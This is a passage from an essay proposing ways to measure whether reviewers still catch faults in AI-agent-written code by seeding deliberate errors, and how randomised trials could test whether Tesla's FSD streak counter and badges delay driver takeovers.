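| Token cost by project | Controlling the budget | Charge the tokens to another project |
| Share of merged changes that a second person reviewed | Finding code that only the agent's operator has checked | Approve changes without reading them |
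| Share of new code that the team rewrites within 30 days | A late sign of missed faults | Delay the fix until day 31 |
| Seeded errors caught, with the false-alarm rate | Measuring whether reviewers find faults | Warn colleagues, or flag everything |

To seed an error, a small group outside the team copies a real change that an agent wrote and adds one fault. The fault should pass the automated tests, because people tend to miss faults that do. The altered copy then enters the normal review queue, and a server lock prevents anyone from merging it. As soon as the reviewer approves or rejects the change, the system reveals the fault. A different reviewer then checks the original version, which may contain real faults.

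Seeding errors in one review in 50 adds about 2% to reviewing time. The results will be too imprecise for a weekly contest. If each member of a team of eight sees five seeded errors a quarter, the team has 40 results, and a catch rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. After a year, the margin falls to about 8 points, which is small enough to detect a serious decline but not to tell which of two similar teams reviews better. Individual results would go only to the reviewer, as practice.

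A reviewer who hands the whole job to an AI may miss bugs that take knowledge of the business to spot. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models reviewed short Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude caught all five textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, in every run. But for bugs that required business knowledge, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. In one case, the model criticised an assumption about sorting in all five runs, missed the real fault in how the function interpolated a rate, and declared the code correct.

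Each experiment used only five functions, so those percentages are weak evidence about AI review in general. They do suggest that if the bugs planted in the code are textbook ones, a dashboard could show a perfect score for a team that no longer reads its code. Using AI is fine if it helps a team catch more real faults, but it becomes a problem when the planted faults are easier for an AI to find than the real ones. The people who plant the faults should therefore base most of them on faults that have previously reached the company's customers.

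Reviewers might also learn to recognise the seeds, for example because they always arrive on Tuesdays or are written in an unfamiliar style. They would then get better at finding seeds without getting better at finding real faults. Using each fault only once and creating seeds by altering real changes makes them harder to recognise. The lock could also fail and release a deliberate bug to customers, so seeding shouldn't start in code that controls payments or medical devices. If managers begin to reward high catch rates, the people choosing the faults will come under pressure to choose easy ones.

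### Why seeded errors don't belong on live roads

The lock makes it safe to seed faults in code review, because a fault that the reviewer misses does no harm. But testing whether a driver will correct a car requires the car to drive incorrectly in traffic.

Even a very reliable backup wouldn't make it acceptable to seed errors in cars on the road. If Tesla seeded one error every 100 miles, then over 29 million miles a day, drivers would face 290,000 errors. If they missed 40%, the car would have to correct 116,000 by itself, and a backup that worked 99.9% of the time would fail to correct 116 of these deliberate errors every day.

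A false obstacle on the car's display would be safer, but it would reward drivers for watching the screen instead of the road. Having drivers acknowledge a sound would show that they are awake, but not that they can spot a hazard. Tesla could stage realistic errors in a simulator or on a closed track. It could also send owners short recordings on their phones and ask when they would take over, much as IIHS did with videos of a weaving trailer. This would measure their judgement, but not how well they pay attention after an hour on the motorway.

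### Who gets the counter

Tesla describes the comparisons in its European safety dashboard as observational, not "causal estimates from a randomized experiment". In its safety report, Tesla argues that comparing Teslas with other Teslas is the most direct and statistically valid approach. A trial could make the same kind of comparison and add random assignment.

Tesla would give one group of drivers the current counter and badges, a second group neither, and a third group the redesign. Everyone would have the same driving software, attention warnings and subscription screen. Tesla would also have to avoid changing the software during the trial, even in ways it leaves out of its release notes. 新浪汽车's *游戏化体验，特斯拉最新版 FSD 可解锁行驶里程庆祝动画！* (2026) points out that the release notes did not mention the badges. A three-month trial would give most regular users time to build a streak.

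The trial should compare existing owners and new subscribers separately. Owners who have had the counter since May might have learned to put off takeovers, and might keep doing so after it disappears. The comparison among new subscribers would show how the counter affects people who have never had it. Members of a household who share a car should be in the same group, because a takeover by one driver ends the other's streak.

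Tesla can already collect much of the data a trial would need. For its study of lane changes, it sent a recording instruction to every car with the newer hardware and FSD enabled, and gathered data on 877 million lane changes in about seven weeks. In Europe, its engineering cars also recorded where drivers were looking, ten times a second. Tesla counted a glance at the screen as a safety check in that study, but a trial of something displayed on the screen would have to count such glances separately.

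The trial should measure how close the car gets to a hazard before the driver acts, as well as time spent distracted, because a driver who watches the road but waits to intervene isn't distracted. Researchers should count crashes and near misses in all of each group's driving, including after a takeover. If they counted only events with FSD on, they could miss a crash or near miss that followed a late takeover.

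### How many drivers, miles and reviews

Trials are usually designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. For two equal groups, these choices enter the formulas as (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85.

For an average, such as the percentage of time distracted, with a standard deviation σ between drivers and a difference δ to detect, each group needs

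n = 2 × 7.85 × σ²/δ².

For events such as crashes, with rates λ₁ and λ₂ per million miles, the number of million miles in each group is

M = 7.85 × (λ₁ + λ₂)/(λ₂ − λ₁)².

For a proportion, such as seeded errors caught, that changes from p₁ to p₂, each group needs

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)².

| Outcome | Change to detect | Calculation | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
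| Time distracted, standard deviation 15 points | Up 2 points | 2 × 7.85 × 225/4 | About 880 drivers |
| Crashes, one per million miles | Up 10% | 7.85 × 2.1/0.01 | About 1.65 billion miles |
| Seeded errors caught | From 60% to 55% | 7.85 × 0.4875/0.0025 | About 1,530 reviews |

Tesla could easily run the distraction trial, since two groups of 880 drivers are about 0.1% of the 1.74 million active subscriptions that Lambert reports. The group size depends on an assumed standard deviation, and if that were 20 points, each group would need about 1,570 drivers. Measuring everyone's distraction for a month before the trial would reduce the number needed. If a driver's distraction before and during the trial had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier figure would cut each group from 880 to about 450.

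An effect concentrated in a few competitive drivers would be harder to find. If the counter raised distraction by 10 points in 5% of drivers and not at all in the rest, the average would rise by only half a point, and the trial would need about 14,000 drivers per group. A trial of only the affected drivers would need fewer than 40 per group. Nobody can identify them perfectly in advance, but Tesla could recruit extra people who have completed long streaks and announce before the trial that it will analyse them separately.

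A trial that measured crashes would have to be much larger. A two-group trial that included every FSD user would take five and a half months at the 20 million miles a day that Drive Tesla Canada reported for early 2026, or almost four months at the later figure of 29 million. With 100,000 volunteers, each averaging about 17 FSD miles a day, it would take more than five years.

The assumed rate of one crash per million miles is roughly right if minor collisions count. Tesla's 2025 data show 382 major and 1,153 minor collisions in 1.91 billion FSD miles, or 0.8 per million miles. The rate for major collisions alone is 0.2 per million, so each group in the trial would need about 8.2 billion miles.

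Automatic emergency braking activations are a more practical measure of safety. An activation means that the car detected a coming crash, though not that one happened. Tesla recorded about 35 activations per million FSD miles, so detecting a 10% rise would take around 47 million miles per group if activations followed the same statistical pattern as crashes. But daily counts varied much more than chance alone would predict, partly because FSD use was growing, so the trial might need several times that mileage. With 100,000 volunteers, it could still finish in months.

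A trial of leaderboards would randomly assign some software teams a token ranking and leave the others without one, with seeded errors in both groups. Because one careless reviewer can supply many of the results, the sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of seeded reviews per person and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 2.9. Each group then needs about 4,440 reviews from 222 people, and somewhat more if colleagues in a team have similar habits.

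### Stopping rules, consent and who holds the data

An independent committee should examine the results while the trial is running. If it checked the results five times at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 14% even if the counter had no effect. The committee therefore needs a stricter standard for early results. It could withdraw the counter if distraction or emergency braking has risen with a p-value below 0.01. It should also investigate every serious crash, and pause the trial if there is good evidence that a driver delayed a takeover to save a streak.

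The committee shouldn't stop the trial early just because the counter looks harmless, since showing that it is harmless requires the full sample. With 880 drivers per group, the 95% margin of error is about 1.4 points, so if the two groups showed the same amount of distraction, the trial would rule out a 2-point rise. That would answer the critics on distraction, though they could still be right about late takeovers.

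Drivers should consent to random assignment and to the use of their cabin-camera data. Telling them that the trial tests whether streaks delay takeovers would make them think about every takeover, so the consent form could say that the trial compares versions of the display and promise a full explanation afterwards. Some streak enthusiasts will refuse to take part because they might lose the counter. Researchers should report how many refuse, because the counter may affect those drivers most.

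Cyclists and other road users can't consent to the trial. But Tesla has already given the counter to its American customers, so removing it for some of them doesn't add to the risk that others face. Introducing the counter in a new country for a trial would be harder to justify. In software companies, employees may find it hard to refuse their employer, so only outside researchers should see individual results.

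Tesla shouldn't be the only party that holds or analyses the data. Koopman dismissed its November 2025 safety figures as "marketing puffery", and a favourable result from Tesla alone would get the same response. A university team could publish its analysis plan in advance and receive the raw logs, with a regulator keeping a copy. Tesla has already spent several months validating its crash data with one regulator, RDW, which also collected its own data and continues to monitor the system on the road. But RDW approved FSD, so it has some interest in finding the system safe, and someone else should lead the analysis.

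### Comparing newer and older Teslas

If Tesla refuses to run a trial, researchers could compare AI4 cars with those that have its older computer, Hardware 3. Tesla-Info lists the Self-Driving app only on the newer hardware, while most other features in the same release reached both. The comparison would subtract the change in older cars from the change in newer ones:

estimated effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (H₁ − H₀),

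where A is the result for AI4 cars, H is the result for Hardware 3 cars, and 0 and 1 mean before and after the counter. Suppose takeovers per 1,000 miles fell from 5.0 to 4.0 in AI4 cars and from 8.0 to 7.6 in the older ones. The estimated effect would be −1.0 − (−0.4), or 0.6 fewer takeovers.

This removes the effect of summer traffic and anything else that changes takeovers equally in both kinds of car, but not the effect of the rest of the May release, which the older cars didn't get. The older cars had been on version 12.6 since early 2025, according to Electrek's *Tesla starts FSD v14 ‘Lite’ rollout to HW3 cars*. So the whole difference of 0.6 could come from a car that drives better.

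The older cars also stopped being a stable comparison group after about six weeks. In late June, Tesla began giving them version 14 Lite, which imitates the newer software on a computer with one-eighth of the memory bandwidth. (Musk puts it at about 15%, according to EVwire.) Drivers with high Safety Scores and influencers got it first, so the earliest users differed from other owners. Many owners then reported overheating and computer failures, according to OECD's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite Update Causes Overheating and Hardware Failures* (2026). A car whose computer has failed stops adding FSD miles, which changes the group again.

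Six weeks is also too short to study crashes. All FSD users together would drive about 1.2 billion miles in that time, but a comparison that subtracts one change from another needs roughly twice the usual data, or 3.3 billion miles for each hardware type before the counter was introduced and the same again after.

Tesla's logs allow a better test that doesn't involve the older cars. If drivers care about badges, they should take over less often just before the 250-mile badge than just after it. The software and nearly all of the drivers are the same before and after. With one takeover every 200 miles on average, about 5% of drivers would take over in any ten-mile stretch. Detecting a fall to 4% would require about 6,700 drivers approaching the badge and as many who had just passed it.

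Researchers could repeat the test for the weeks between May 17 and June 12, when cars had the counter but no badges, to see whether the round number alone had an effect. Tesla also has records from version 14.3.2, which had the menu of takeover reasons but no counter, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Summon got insanely good in FSD v14.3.2*. Those records could show whether any change comes mainly from takeovers that drivers label as minor, although Tesla changed the labels in the next release.

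A dip in takeovers before 250 miles would be strong evidence that some drivers put them off for a badge. If there is no dip, the counter could still be making drivers equally reluctant to take over at every mile, and only a randomised trial would detect that.
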